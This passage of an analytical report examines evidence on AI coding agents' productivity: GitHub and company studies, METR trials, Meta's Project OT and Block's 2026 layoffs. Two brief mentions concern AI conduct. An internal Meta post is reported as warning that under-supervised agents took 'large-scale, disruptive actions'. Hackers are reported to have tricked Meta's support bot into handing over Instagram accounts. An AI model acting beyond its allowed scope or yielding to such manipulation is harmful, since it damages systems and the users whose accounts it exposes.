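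Jellyfish publishes a far larger figure from its own customers. Companies in the top quarter for AI adoption merged twice as many pull requests as low adopters. This compares different companies without adjustment, and some of the heavy users were probably faster to begin with. AI may still explain some of the gap, because the top quarter uses the tools more than the average adopter does. Chen and Stratton's estimate is a better guide to what adoption will do for a company, because it compares each firm with its own past.

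### Releases by 100,000 developers

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 individual developers, rather than firms, on GitHub, the dominant website for storing and sharing code. They combined GitHub's public records with Microsoft's private data on who used Microsoft's coding tools. They identified users of other companies' agents by the traces those agents leave, such as the instruction file that Anthropic's Claude Code reads when it starts work.

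Developers tend to try a new tool when they are busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the busy spell to the tool. Demirer and colleagues instead compared each adopter with a developer's record from exactly one year earlier, choosing someone who had been about as active over the previous 12 weeks and had also submitted a pull request on the corresponding date. They used the earlier year because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately, and one who had really avoided it might have been less committed than the adopters.

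Matching across years could wrongly credit AI with the effects of other changes during that time. As a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. The estimated effect of Docker, a software packaging tool that may well help developers, settled at 23%. These results suggest that the method exaggerates somewhat at worst, and the effects of agents were much larger.

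The table gives the rounded change in each developer's weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Projects" are the separate collections of code a developer contributed to.

| | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete (2022) | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents that a developer supervises (2025) | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
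| Agents that work alone (2025) | +658% | +34% | +72% | +14% | none possible |
| Sum | +1,628% | +179% | +148% | +53% | +30% |

The study's headline figures are 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues estimated the effect of autocomplete from people who adopted it in 2022 and the effects of agents from people who adopted them in 2025, then added the results. The totals were therefore not measured in any single group of developers.

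The gains shrink towards the end of the chain for every tool, and they shrank more for supervised agents than for autocomplete. The increase in releases was about 28% of the increase in commits for autocomplete (10.2 against 35.9) and about 19% for supervised agents (20.3 against 109.1). Agents therefore brought twice as many extra releases as autocomplete, but a smaller share of the extra code reached users. Claude Code's adopters made 29% more releases, while adopters of OpenAI's Codex and of GitHub's own supervised agent showed no detectable change.

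These percentages probably overstate what a company would gain, because they are averages of each developer's percentage gain. Suppose one developer goes from one commit a week to two, and another goes from 100 to 110. Their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. Demirer and colleagues found that supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who averaged about 21 commits a week. Most professional engineers probably resemble the most active group.

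The release figures have further limits. Demirer and colleagues could calculate a percentage change only for developers who had made a release in the weeks before adoption, about 12% of the sample. Releases also lag behind code, and the rise was still building gradually during the 30 weeks. The data cover only public code, but companies keep most of their software private. Company reviewers may be stricter than volunteers or have more time.

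### New apps without new users

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether app stores and other software sites were receiving more new software. The number of new iPhone apps was 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. The number of new apps in Google's app store had been falling each year, but the decline stopped and partly reversed. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

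Total use of new software did not rise, however. The researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps collected in their first three months. The totals for iPhone and Android apps were about the same in 2025 as in 2024, and the total for Chrome extensions continued to fall. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that the additional apps brought consumers little benefit and did little to give them apps that suited them better. The evidence for the second claim is weaker than they suggest. If the number of new apps doubles while the share that reach ten ratings falls from 21% to 14%, the number that reach ten ratings still rises by a third. Some people may also have found a better app and spent the same amount of time on it as on the old one.

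Total app use may have stayed flat because the new apps were poor, or because people have limited time for apps, however good they are. Demirer and colleagues say they cannot tell which. If time is the limit, no improvement in coding will raise use much. Business software would be less affected, because a company that builds a tool for its own accounts department already knows who will use it.

### How a bottleneck limits output

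Economists describe such a process with a formula that includes a measure of how easily one input can replace another. Demirer and colleagues put this "elasticity of substitution" at 0.25 for the code coming into a stage and the human effort at that stage. At zero, the two would have to be combined in fixed proportions, like bicycles and riders, and 0.25 is close to that. Above one, enough code could make up for any shortage of people.

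In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, output Y depends on code C and human effort H as follows:

Y = (0.5·C^-3 + 0.5·H^-3)^(-1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. Before agents, C, H and Y are all 1. Suppose C rises to 2.8, the study's cumulative gain in commits, while H stays at 1. Raising 2.8 to the power −3 gives about 0.046, and half of that is 0.023. Adding the 0.5 from human effort gives 0.523, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives 1.24, so 180% more code yields 24% more output. With unlimited code, the first term falls to zero and output is 0.5^(-1/3), or 1.26, so a company that has already multiplied its code by 2.8 has almost nothing left to gain from writing more.

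If better tools or a new process made reviewers 25% more effective, raising H to 1.25, output would be 1.53 with the same 2.8 times as much code. In this model, that modest improvement in reviewing would raise output more than an unlimited supply of code. This is the best theoretical argument for reorganising around agents, as long as the company changes the stage that is holding up the work.

The equal weights and the single stage are simplifications that affect the result. Demirer and colleagues fitted their model to the autocomplete results, gave the incoming code a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and applied the formula five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases. Each step then limits the gain less, but the losses accumulate. With their values, even unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Supervised agents raised releases by 20%, so they must also have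 helped with later steps, such as preparing commits and pull requests. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the pattern at the intermediate steps.

The model is a rough guide at best. The researchers chose its two adjustable numbers to fit five data points from a 2022 tool, and they call the exercise suggestive. The model also assumes that human effort stays fixed at every later stage, but developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it. Over a year or two, a company could move enough people to the bottleneck to do considerably better than the model predicts.

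### A company that doubled its pull requests

One company did change how it reviewed code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business-software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of coding agents. Its engineers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, so they reached the target in the tenth month.

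He and colleagues then estimated how much of the doubling came from AI. They compared the change in each developer's pull requests after starting to use AI with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same in those months. By this method, AI multiplied pull requests by about 1.5 at the level of use in April 2026. Pull requests rose only about 12% when developers first adopted the tools, and the rest of this gain came with accumulated use. The rest of the doubling came from growth among all developers at once in early 2026, and He and colleagues could not tell whether AI caused it. They therefore estimate that AI multiplied pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09. Two stricter statistical methods gave much smaller gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant by the usual standard. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

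Engineers do not appear to have split their work into smaller pull requests to meet the target. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features grew faster than the total. Longer working hours accounted for at most a fifth of the gain. These checks do not measure whether the added features were worth having.

The heaviest users produced about three times as many pull requests as before, while light users gained nothing. He and colleagues caution that high productivity may lead to heavy use as much as result from it. Early adopters were far more productive than their coworkers even before they had the tools. Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. A bank or an airline whose systems date from the 1990s should therefore expect smaller gains than a young software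 company.

The company's review process changed more than its engineers' speed did. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The company responded by giving much of the work to AI reviewers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People left written comments on 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved many of the others without writing anything.

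In terms of the formula, the company raised H by replacing some human effort with machines. It is too early to say how well this worked. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change stayed flat, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. But He and colleagues had no data on outages, defects that customers found, or how hard the code will be to maintain. They also did not measure releases or use, so the doubling is a gain in the middle of the chain, at a company they regard as close to the best case.

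Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times, so Claude Code spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. The current spending, about $10,000 a year per developer, is still small compared with an engineer's salary, but it would have to be subtracted from the gain when calculating total factor productivity.

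### How fast developers think they are

Executives often rely on their engineers' own estimates of how much AI helps, but these can be wrong. In the best-known test of such estimates, in early 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

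The slowdown is now out of date. The developers mostly used models such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7, according to a participant's post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*. The participant found a slowdown plausible on the kind of tasks in the trial, objected to people reading more into it, and admitted that the trial had left them less sure of their own sense of being faster. Developers' misperception of their speed is more likely to have lasted than the slowdown, because better models do not make people better at guessing how long a task would have taken without them.

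METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had taken part before (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 newcomers (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is clearly different from zero, and METR considers both unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

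Some developers refused to take part for that reason, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer avoided submitting jobs that an agent could finish in two hours and a person in 20. Holding back such tasks could hide much of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take ten hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 84, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the two tasks that AI does well, the trial finds no saving.

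METR thinks its new estimates are probably too low, and that developers were faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before. The refusals look like strong evidence of that, since developers turned down money to keep their tools. But this again infers productivity from behaviour, this time that of developers rather than companies. The developers of 2025 also thought that AI made them faster, and timing their work showed that it did not. Developers may also prefer working with an agent because it is less tiring, which is a benefit but not an increase in output.

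A later survey by METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, about AI's effect on their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but put the increase in the value of the work at between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some low-priority jobs so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might have an agent build an interactive chart that would have taken her a week by hand, but that she would never have made without AI.

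Even the lower figures may be too high. Seven people claimed a tenfold gain on at least two questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial in which METR found a slowdown, reported the smallest gains of any group. Respondents also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, while that trial was running. The trial had different participants doing different work, so it does not prove the respondents wrong.

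Estimates of hours saved are more modest. Engineering Enablement's *AI Impact Report* (2026), from the newsletter of the measurement company DX, found that junior engineers who use AI every day save 4.9 hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would allow about 14% more work (40/35.1) if they spent the saved hours as productively as the rest. This is much closer to Chen and Stratton's 12% ceiling on finished work than to the threefold speed-up in METR's survey.

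### What newer models change

Most of these data come from tools developers have since replaced. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted agents in 2025, and the records of coding activity in all three large studies end in March or April 2026. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and stronger models have followed.

The two studies of the effect of new models disagree. Demirer and colleagues tracked people who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Their gain in commits fell and then levelled off while Opus 4 and 4.1 were the leading models, and rose sharply once Opus 4.5 came out. The researchers infer that the increase came more from better models than from practice. A study by He and colleagues found that gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and that the gap between AI users and non-users did not widen after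 any of three model releases.

The disagreement matters to companies deciding when to retool. If practice and reorganisation drive the gains, companies that started early should keep a lead. If better models drive them, a company that waits a year can get most of the benefit without the disruption. Demirer and colleagues' evidence on this point is somewhat stronger. At the company He and colleagues studied, only 36 developers were still working without AI after the release of Opus 4.6, too few for a precise comparison. Better models could also explain the company-wide growth in early 2026, whose cause He and colleagues' method could not identify.

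Better models could write code that needs less checking, or do the checking themselves, which would raise pass-through as well as the amount of code. Demirer and colleagues therefore expect the gap between code and releases to narrow, and the iPhone app figures, which were still accelerating in 2026, are consistent with that. Other reports suggest that the bottleneck persisted into mid-2026. According to O'Reilly, data on 28 million runs of CircleCI, a service that automatically builds and tests code, show heavy activity in the side branches where developers try out changes, but flat or falling activity in the main programs. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, said in June that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, but that verification, code review and security now did.

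None of the large studies follows releases or completed work with the models of late 2026, so they can't show whether pass-through has risen since the spring. A company could check its own pass-through by using existing records to compare growth in pull requests with growth in the features customers use. If pull requests have doubled and features have grown by a tenth, speeding up review will help the company more than a better coding agent.

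## Meta's plan to replace teams with agents, 2026

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, found in June 2026 that changes to its internal software had more than tripled in a year, while the number of new and improved features reaching users had risen by about a third. By then it had laid off a tenth of its staff as the first step in a plan that assumed much larger gains.

Most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from Katie Paul's Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, published on 26 August 2026. Paul used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and interviewed more than 20 people, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Meta confirmed the outline of the plan but declined to comment on the internal data.

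### Project OT

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and his senior managers drew up the plan, called Project OT for Organisation Transformation, at a retreat in Hawaii in January. Agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and smaller "talent-dense" groups would supervise the agents. Executives explored scenarios in which many teams shrank by as much as 60%, with a first wave of changes in May and another in November. Some people would move to new units and others would lose their jobs. One human-resources executive expected the layoffs to be at least as large as those of 2022 and 2023, when Meta cut about 25% of its workforce.

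The executives had some evidence that small teams could work. In 2025 Ime Archibong, a vice president of product management, started a pilot with five "tech pods", each with two or three engineers and a designer. According to TechSpot, Archibong expected the pods to build prototypes in four-week sprints instead of following six-month plans. Arise News' *Meta’s AI Workforce Revolution Falters As Zuckerberg Scraps Second Layoff Wave* reports that by October Meta was encouraging other teams to adopt the model through an internal "AI-Native Playbook". Product teams of 10 to 20 specialists would become pods of three to five, and engineers, designers and product managers would share the title "builder". But prototyping is the kind of work that agents speed up most, so even a very successful pilot would not have shown that a pod could maintain a service used by billions of people.

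Executives had also visited startups in Asia and admired how they were organised around AI. Gergely points out that such companies were never large. They stayed small as they grew, whereas within a year Meta would have had to dismiss or move people who understood its systems.

Zuckerberg told investors in January that "a single, very talented person" could now complete projects that once needed big teams, according to Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026). When Reuters reported in March that Meta planned to cut 20% of its staff, a spokesperson called the story "speculative reporting about theoretical approaches", according to Jordamøn's *Meta Doubles Down* (2026).

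On the night of 19 May, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November wave. The next day Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, or 10% of its staff. It also moved 7,000 people to AI projects, according to NPR's *Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI* (2026). By the end of May, some engineering units had lost up to 30% of their people to layoffs and transfers.

Meta replied to the investigation that it had asked some teams to plan for various scenarios and had not gone ahead with all of them, and that "it was never assumed we would". It added that the 60% figure applied only to certain teams and that several major units had taken no part. This is reasonable, because companies often plan for cuts that they never make. But Meta also confirmed that it had planned two waves of job cuts. Its leaders cancelled the second before deciding how many people would lose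 their jobs. Gergely guesses that Meta was aiming to cut 30 to 40% of the whole company.

### What the internal figures count

*220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features* (Cornelißen, 2026) attributes the first two figures below to a post that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote for staff in early June. All four figures are comparisons with a year earlier.

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
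|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Changes to Meta's internal software platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Features | Changes that reached users as new or upgraded features | +36% |
| Major incidents | Large technical and security failures, including service disruptions and possible data leaks | +40% |
| Time spent on incidents | Hours that employees spent dealing with those failures | +70% |

Code changes rose 220% and features rose 36%, so features per code change fell by more than half (1.36 / 3.2 ≈ 0.43). The percentage growth in features was about 16% of that in code changes, close to the 17% that Demirer and colleagues' headline figures imply for releases and commits on GitHub.

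The ratio is an imperfect measure of pass-through because the two figures cover different work. Much of the work on internal platforms is not meant to produce features. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent tool that removes unused code, moves programs to newer frameworks and fixes broken tests, and that was merging about 3,000 changes a week. If agents were clearing years of neglected maintenance, the number of code changes would rise sharply without adding any features, and the work could still be worth doing.

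Adams and colleagues, all engineers at Meta, also reported that code changes per developer rose by 51% over a year, and that agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. If Meta had roughly as many developers as the year before, features per change fell by only about 10% (1.36/1.51). However, the number of significant lines in each change that a person merged rose by 105.9%. If all changes grew that much, each developer was producing about 3.1 times as many lines (1.51 × 2.06), and features per line fell by more than half. So Meta's engineers and agents were producing more code for each new feature, but how much more depends on whether one counts changes or lines.

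Adams and colleagues found the same bottleneck in code review as the large studies. Reviewers were looking at a shrinking share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. Meta responded with RADAR, a system that estimates how risky each change is, has an AI model read it, and merges the safest changes without waiting for a person. RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. The changes it reviewed caused production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes, but RADAR accepts only changes that already look safe, so a lower rate is to be expected.

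### A gain of 36%

The 36% increase in features fell short of the plan but would still be a very large gain. It measures finished work and is three times the largest gain that Chen and Stratton's estimates allow for the average adopter of agents. Two years of growth at Meta's rate would bring 85% more features (1.36 × 1.36), while output per hour in American manufacturing rose by 72% over the whole of the 1920s.

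That would be a real rise in productivity only if the growth lasts and quality holds, and the evidence on quality is mixed. Major incidents rose by 40%, barely faster than features, so each new feature came with about as many major incidents as before. But each incident took about 21% more staff time (1.70/1.40). The 36% already reflects that lost time, because employees shipped the extra features despite it, but harm to users still needs to be deducted. In June hackers tricked Meta's AI customer-support bot into giving them access to high-profile Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. Agents may not have caused most of the extra incidents, although an internal post in April had warned that agents without enough supervision were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions".

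A count of features also does not measure how much users value them, because ten small upgrades add more to the count than one product that millions of people want. The figure leaves out the cost of running the agents.

Even if the 36% gain is accepted in full, it could not have supported the 60% team cuts in the boldest version of Project OT. A ten-person team cut by 60% has four people left, who must each produce 2.5 times as much to keep output steady. If each person produces 36% more, the same work needs about 7.4 people (10/1.36), which allows a cut of 26%. The layoffs of 20 May were well within that limit.

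The calculation favours small teams because it assumes output divides evenly between people. Gergely argues that a healthy on-call rota, in which engineers take turns handling emergencies, needs at least six engineers. A pod of three to five is too small to run one, however quickly its agents write code. He reports that some teams struggled after losing 30 to 40% of their people, and that others lost the engineers who knew their systems best when Meta moved those engineers to AI training. Bosworth's figures are weak evidence about such teams because he wrote only about two weeks after the layoffs, so the features he counted came mostly from teams that had not yet shrunk.

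### Targets for AI-written code

Meta had also told its engineers how much AI to use, which makes its code figures harder to interpret. It wanted 65% of its engineers to use AI for more than three quarters of their committed code by the middle of 2026, according to Particle News. Guidance to staff tied performance reviews to "AI-driven impact".

Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines of code a month, 600 of them with AI, and wants to raise the AI share to 75%. She could have the agent write 150 of the lines she now writes herself, as the managers intended. But if she prefers to keep writing her own 400 lines, she can meet the target by having the agent write 1,200 lines instead of 600. Her output would rise by 60%, to 1,600 lines a month, but users may gain nothing.

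Nobody outside Meta knows how much of the growth in code came from this sort of thing. Most engineers probably did not set out to cheat, but a target can have the same effect on honest engineers, for instance by making them less willing to delete unnecessary code an agent wrote, or more willing to start low-value jobs an agent can do easily. Features are harder to inflate because each one has to get through review and release, so the 36% figure for features is more reliable than the 220% figure for code. It would be less reliable if managers started to set targets for features too.

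Tying reviews to AI also gives employees a reason to credit AI with work they would have done anyway, which could distort any internal survey of time saved. And because nearly all engineers use AI, Meta has few who work without it to compare with the rest.

Some of Meta's AI use had little to do with productivity. In mid-2026 Maher Saba, a vice president, asked engineers across the company to make at least one code change a week with MetaCode, Meta's own coding agent, and to submit corrections when it made mistakes. The aim was to improve Meta's models, according to The Information. Meta also reassigned engineers to write software puzzles as training data. A company that sells AI has good reason to use its own agents even when they are slower than a person, so its usage figures are weaker evidence of productivity gains than those of a bank or a retailer.

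### Why Zuckerberg cancelled the second wave

Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind. Its investigation describes disappointing agents, an employee revolt and doubts among investors, and what the reversal proves would depend on which of these caused it.

In July Zuckerberg told staff that the agents' development over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", though he still expected benefits within three to six months. Infrastructure teams had warned about reliability as early as March, so he could have known of the problems by 19 May. But Bosworth's comparison of code and features appeared only in June, and executives may not have seen those figures when they cancelled the second wave. If they cancelled it because of the agents' performance, they were responding to evidence about productivity, as the argument from behaviour predicts.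 But they had planned the cuts months before they had much of that evidence.

Employees were certainly angry. More than 1,500 signed a petition against software that recorded their computer use to train AI, according to Financial News (2026), and many believed they were training their own replacements. In Meta's half-year survey, the share of staff with a favourable view of the company fell from 74% to 55%. After the layoffs, Zuckerberg wrote that he expected no more company-wide layoffs in 2026 and that employees needed more stability. In a June memo, he admitted that Meta had "made mistakes" in the overhaul (IBTimes UK, *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'*). If the revolt caused the reversal, the reversal is not evidence about the agents, because a company that fears losing its best engineers might drop cuts that would have worked.

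Investors are the least convincing explanation. They did have doubts about Meta's spending on AI, and its shares plunged in October 2025 when Zuckerberg said that this spending would rise further, according to Bloomberg's *Meta’s 2026 Plan to Spend Even More on AI Shakes Investors* (2025). But investors who worry about costs usually want more layoffs. In March, Reuters reported that Meta was planning cuts partly to offset the cost of AI infrastructure (Fortune, 2026). Even if each of the 8,000 jobs cost $500,000 a year, which is probably too high, cutting them would save only $4 billion, or about 3% of the $130 billion or more that Meta planned to spend on AI chips and infrastructure in 2026.

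The revolt fits the timing best. Zuckerberg made the decision just before the layoffs and afterwards explained it to staff in terms of stability. But he may have had several reasons, and if he had lost confidence in the technology, he might well have preferred to talk about his employees' peace of mind.

### Meta since August

Meta has kept reorganising, and at least 11 units had adopted pods by June. Zuckerberg's promise allows cuts to single teams in 2026 and larger cuts in 2027. In October, *How Meta Built Forum With AI-Native Engineering* (Guo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) described how Meta's engineers had adopted "a whole new way of working" to build Forum, an app for people who use Facebook groups. A new app is a favourable case for agents, because the company that He and colleagues studied gained much more from them in recent code than in old code.

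Meta has also worked on checking code, the step that has held up its engineers. Two weeks after the article on Forum, *Catching Bugs Before They Land* (Thummala, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) described a system in which AI models write tests to catch bugs before a change is merged.

Meta's accounts can't show whether these changes have raised productivity. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose 26% from a year earlier, while costs rose 68% and operating income fell 37%. Zuckerberg said that Meta was "seeing velocity across the board" but gave no count of features alongside the results. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) attributes the fall in profit to billions of dollars in legal settlements and a sharp rise in AI spending, so the fall is not a sign that agents have failed inside the company.

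Revenue per employee would give the opposite impression. Meta had about 79,000 staff in March. It listed 75,472 at the end of June, but The Next Web says that figure still included about 8,000 people leaving under the May cut. About 67,500 would remain if Meta hired nobody else. If Meta also had about 79,000 staff a year earlier, 26% more revenue would mean almost 50% more revenue per remaining employee. Most of that increase would come from sales growth and the rest from the smaller workforce. The May layoffs account for about 8,000 of the 11,500 fewer employees.

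## Block's 40% staff cut, 2026

On 26 February 2026 Block, which owns the payments app Cash App and the shop-payments business Square, announced that it would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. Block made the cut all at once, whereas Meta planned two waves of cuts and cancelled the second. Block's profits have grown quickly since then. Adams (2026) reported in *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* that by August the chief executive, Jack Dorsey, was recommending the same strategy to other businesses.

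### Dorsey's reasons

Dorsey explained the cut in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. He wrote that AI tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company" and that a much smaller team using them could do more and better work. He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Block was growing at the time. Its gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing its services) rose 17% in 2025, and the growth rate increased every quarter.

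The decision seems to have been quick. According to Fortune (2026), Dorsey and other leaders tried new AI models over the December holidays, found them much more capable than before, and agreed on their return that the company would have to change size. Fortune names Anthropic's Opus 4.6 as one of the models, but Anthropic released it only in February, so the leaders had probably used its predecessor. They had longer experience with agents than this story suggests, because Block had built its own, called goose, in early 2024. Still, two months is very little time to work out how a company could do without 4,000 people.

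Block also claimed that each engineer was shipping 40% more code. If all of the extra code had been useful to customers, Block could have done the same engineering with 29% fewer engineers (1 − 1/1.4). Chen and Stratton's data imply that at most about half of the extra code becomes finished work, which would justify a cut of only about 17% (1 − 1/1.2). Going from 10,000 people to 6,000 without losing output requires each remaining person to do 67% more work. The claim also doesn't cover the other departments that lost staff. Dorsey must therefore have been counting on something else as well, such as future improvements in the models or the company having had more people than it needed.

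### Gross profit per employee

The cut looks best when measured by gross profit per employee. In 2025 Block made $10.36 billion in gross profit with about 10,000 staff, or $1.04 million each. On the day of the cut it forecast $12.20 billion for 2026, which would almost double the figure to $2.03 million for each of 6,000 staff.

Gross profit rises by a factor of 1.18 (12.20/10.36), and the smaller headcount raises gross profit per employee by a further factor of 1.67 (10,000/6,000). Because these factors multiply, their shares of the total rise can be measured with logarithms, which add. The logarithms are 0.16 and 0.51, for a total of 0.67. Profit growth therefore accounts for about a quarter of the rise (0.16/0.67) and the smaller headcount for about three quarters.

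Most of the profit growth had nothing to do with the cut either. Block had already forecast 17% growth for 2026 at an earlier investor meeting, and it raised the forecast to only 18% when it announced the layoffs. The calculation also divides a full year's profit by the number of staff after the cut, although the larger workforce was there for the first two months. If everyone who was laid off had left at the end of February, average staff for the year would be about 6,700, and profit per employee would fall to $1.83 million.

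Even so, there is a good argument that the rise is real. In November, Shaju and Srivastava (2026) reported in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* that Block now expected a gross profit of $12.63 billion for 2026. That is about 4% more than it had expected with 10,000 people, and it now has 6,000. The people who left were evidently not essential to this year's gross profit.

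A single year's gross profit is a poor test of whether Block can manage without the staff it cut. A payments company earns most of this year's gross profit from products it built in earlier years, just as a publisher that dismissed half of its editors would still sell the books already in the shops. Many of Block's staff were developing products that would have earned money later.

Gross profit per employee also depends on prices. 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026) reported that Block's gross profit from bitcoin fell by half in the third quarter, to $52 million, mainly because Block chose to lower some of its trading fees. This reduced gross profit per employee, although customers got the same service.

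### Results since the cut

The following figures come from Block's shareholder letters and press reports of its third-quarter results. Growth is from a year earlier. Consumer lending is the value of new loans, including "buy now, pay later" purchases. Adjusted operating income excludes the costs of the layoffs and legal cases.

| Quarter | Growth in gross profit | Growth in consumer lending | Adjusted operating income |
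|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 9% | 32% | $466m |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | 40% | $550m |
| Q3 2025 | 18% | 51% | $480m |
| Q4 2025 | 24% | 69% | $588m |
| Q1 2026 (cut on 26 February) | 27% | 82% | $728m |
| Q2 2026 | 25% | 59% | $864m |
| Q3 2026 | 22% | 40% | $923m |

Block's profits are much less impressive under standard accounting rules. Its *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reported an operating loss of $172 million in the first quarter, after $743 million of restructuring, legal and other charges. Operating income in the second quarter was $447 million, down from $484 million a year earlier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) reported another $435 million of charges in the third quarter, mostly for legal cases. The adjusted figure is probably the better guide to what the smaller company costs to run, but it leaves out the cost of making the cuts.

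商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) puts the cost of the restructuring at about $495 million. It also reports that third-quarter spending on product development fell 11% from a year earlier, to $636 million, and concludes that AI is filling the gap left by the staff. The fall is surprisingly small for a company that cut over 40% of its staff. Product development spending had already fallen 8% in the last quarter of 2025, before the cut, because Block spent less on software and cloud computing. It fell 16% in the second quarter of 2026, which Block attributed to lower staff costs. At the third quarter's rate, Block saves about $315 million a year on product development, which would cover the restructuring cost in about a year and a half, or sooner with savings in other departments.

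In the third quarter, Block's adjusted operating income was about $440 million higher than a year earlier. Gross profit rose by about $570 million, while losses on loans and payments, which Block counts as an operating expense, rose by about $240 million. All other adjusted costs together fell by about $110 million, which accounts for only a quarter of the rise in adjusted operating income. That fall understates what the layoffs saved, because Block was spending more on other things, including 21% more on sales and marketing in the second quarter.

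### The part played by lending

In the table, gross profit growth and lending growth both climbed through 2025, peaked in the first quarter of 2026 and have slowed since. The table covers only seven quarters, and some connection is inevitable because income from loans is part of gross profit. In the second quarter, gross profit rose by $629 million, and $387 million of that, or 62%, came from the division that includes Cash App's loans.

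New loans through Cash App Borrow, Block's short-term loan product, more than tripled in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, while Block still had its old workforce. Growth was accelerating before the cut and has slowed for two quarters since, which is hard to explain if the smaller workforce caused the growth of 2026.

Lending also inflates gross profit, which includes loan income but doesn't subtract unpaid loans. Shaju and Srivastava reported that these losses at Block rose 65.6% in the third quarter, to $601.7 million. After subtracting them, third-quarter gross profit grew by between 14 and 15%, not 22%. Block says that its loss rate remains healthy and that losses have grown mainly because it lends more. The rest of its figures are consistent with this, but an expanding lender's losses usually look lowest before its newest customers have been through a recession.

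Lending depends more on capital than on staff, and Block put $1.8 billion of capital into its loans in the year to June. When a company moves into a business like this, its output per hour can rise a lot while its total factor productivity rises much less.

Square is a better place to look for gains from AI because loans matter less to it. Its gross profit growth rose from 7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 14% in the third quarter of 2026. Block credits new customers and greater use of its software, helped by the simpler pricing it introduced in October 2025. It has also outsourced more sales to partners and expanded its own sales effort. Faster product development may well have contributed, but the price change came before the layoffs, and no one outside Block can separate its effect from that of the agents.

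### The share price and layoffs blamed on AI

Block's shares rose 24% in after-hours trading following the announcement of the cut, according to PYMNTS's *Block Slashes Staff as Primary Banking Actives Jump 22% to 9.3M*, and Kurtenbach (2026) reported a rise of more than 20% before the market opened the next morning. Some of the rise was a response to other news, because Block published strong fourth-quarter results and a higher profit forecast on the same day.

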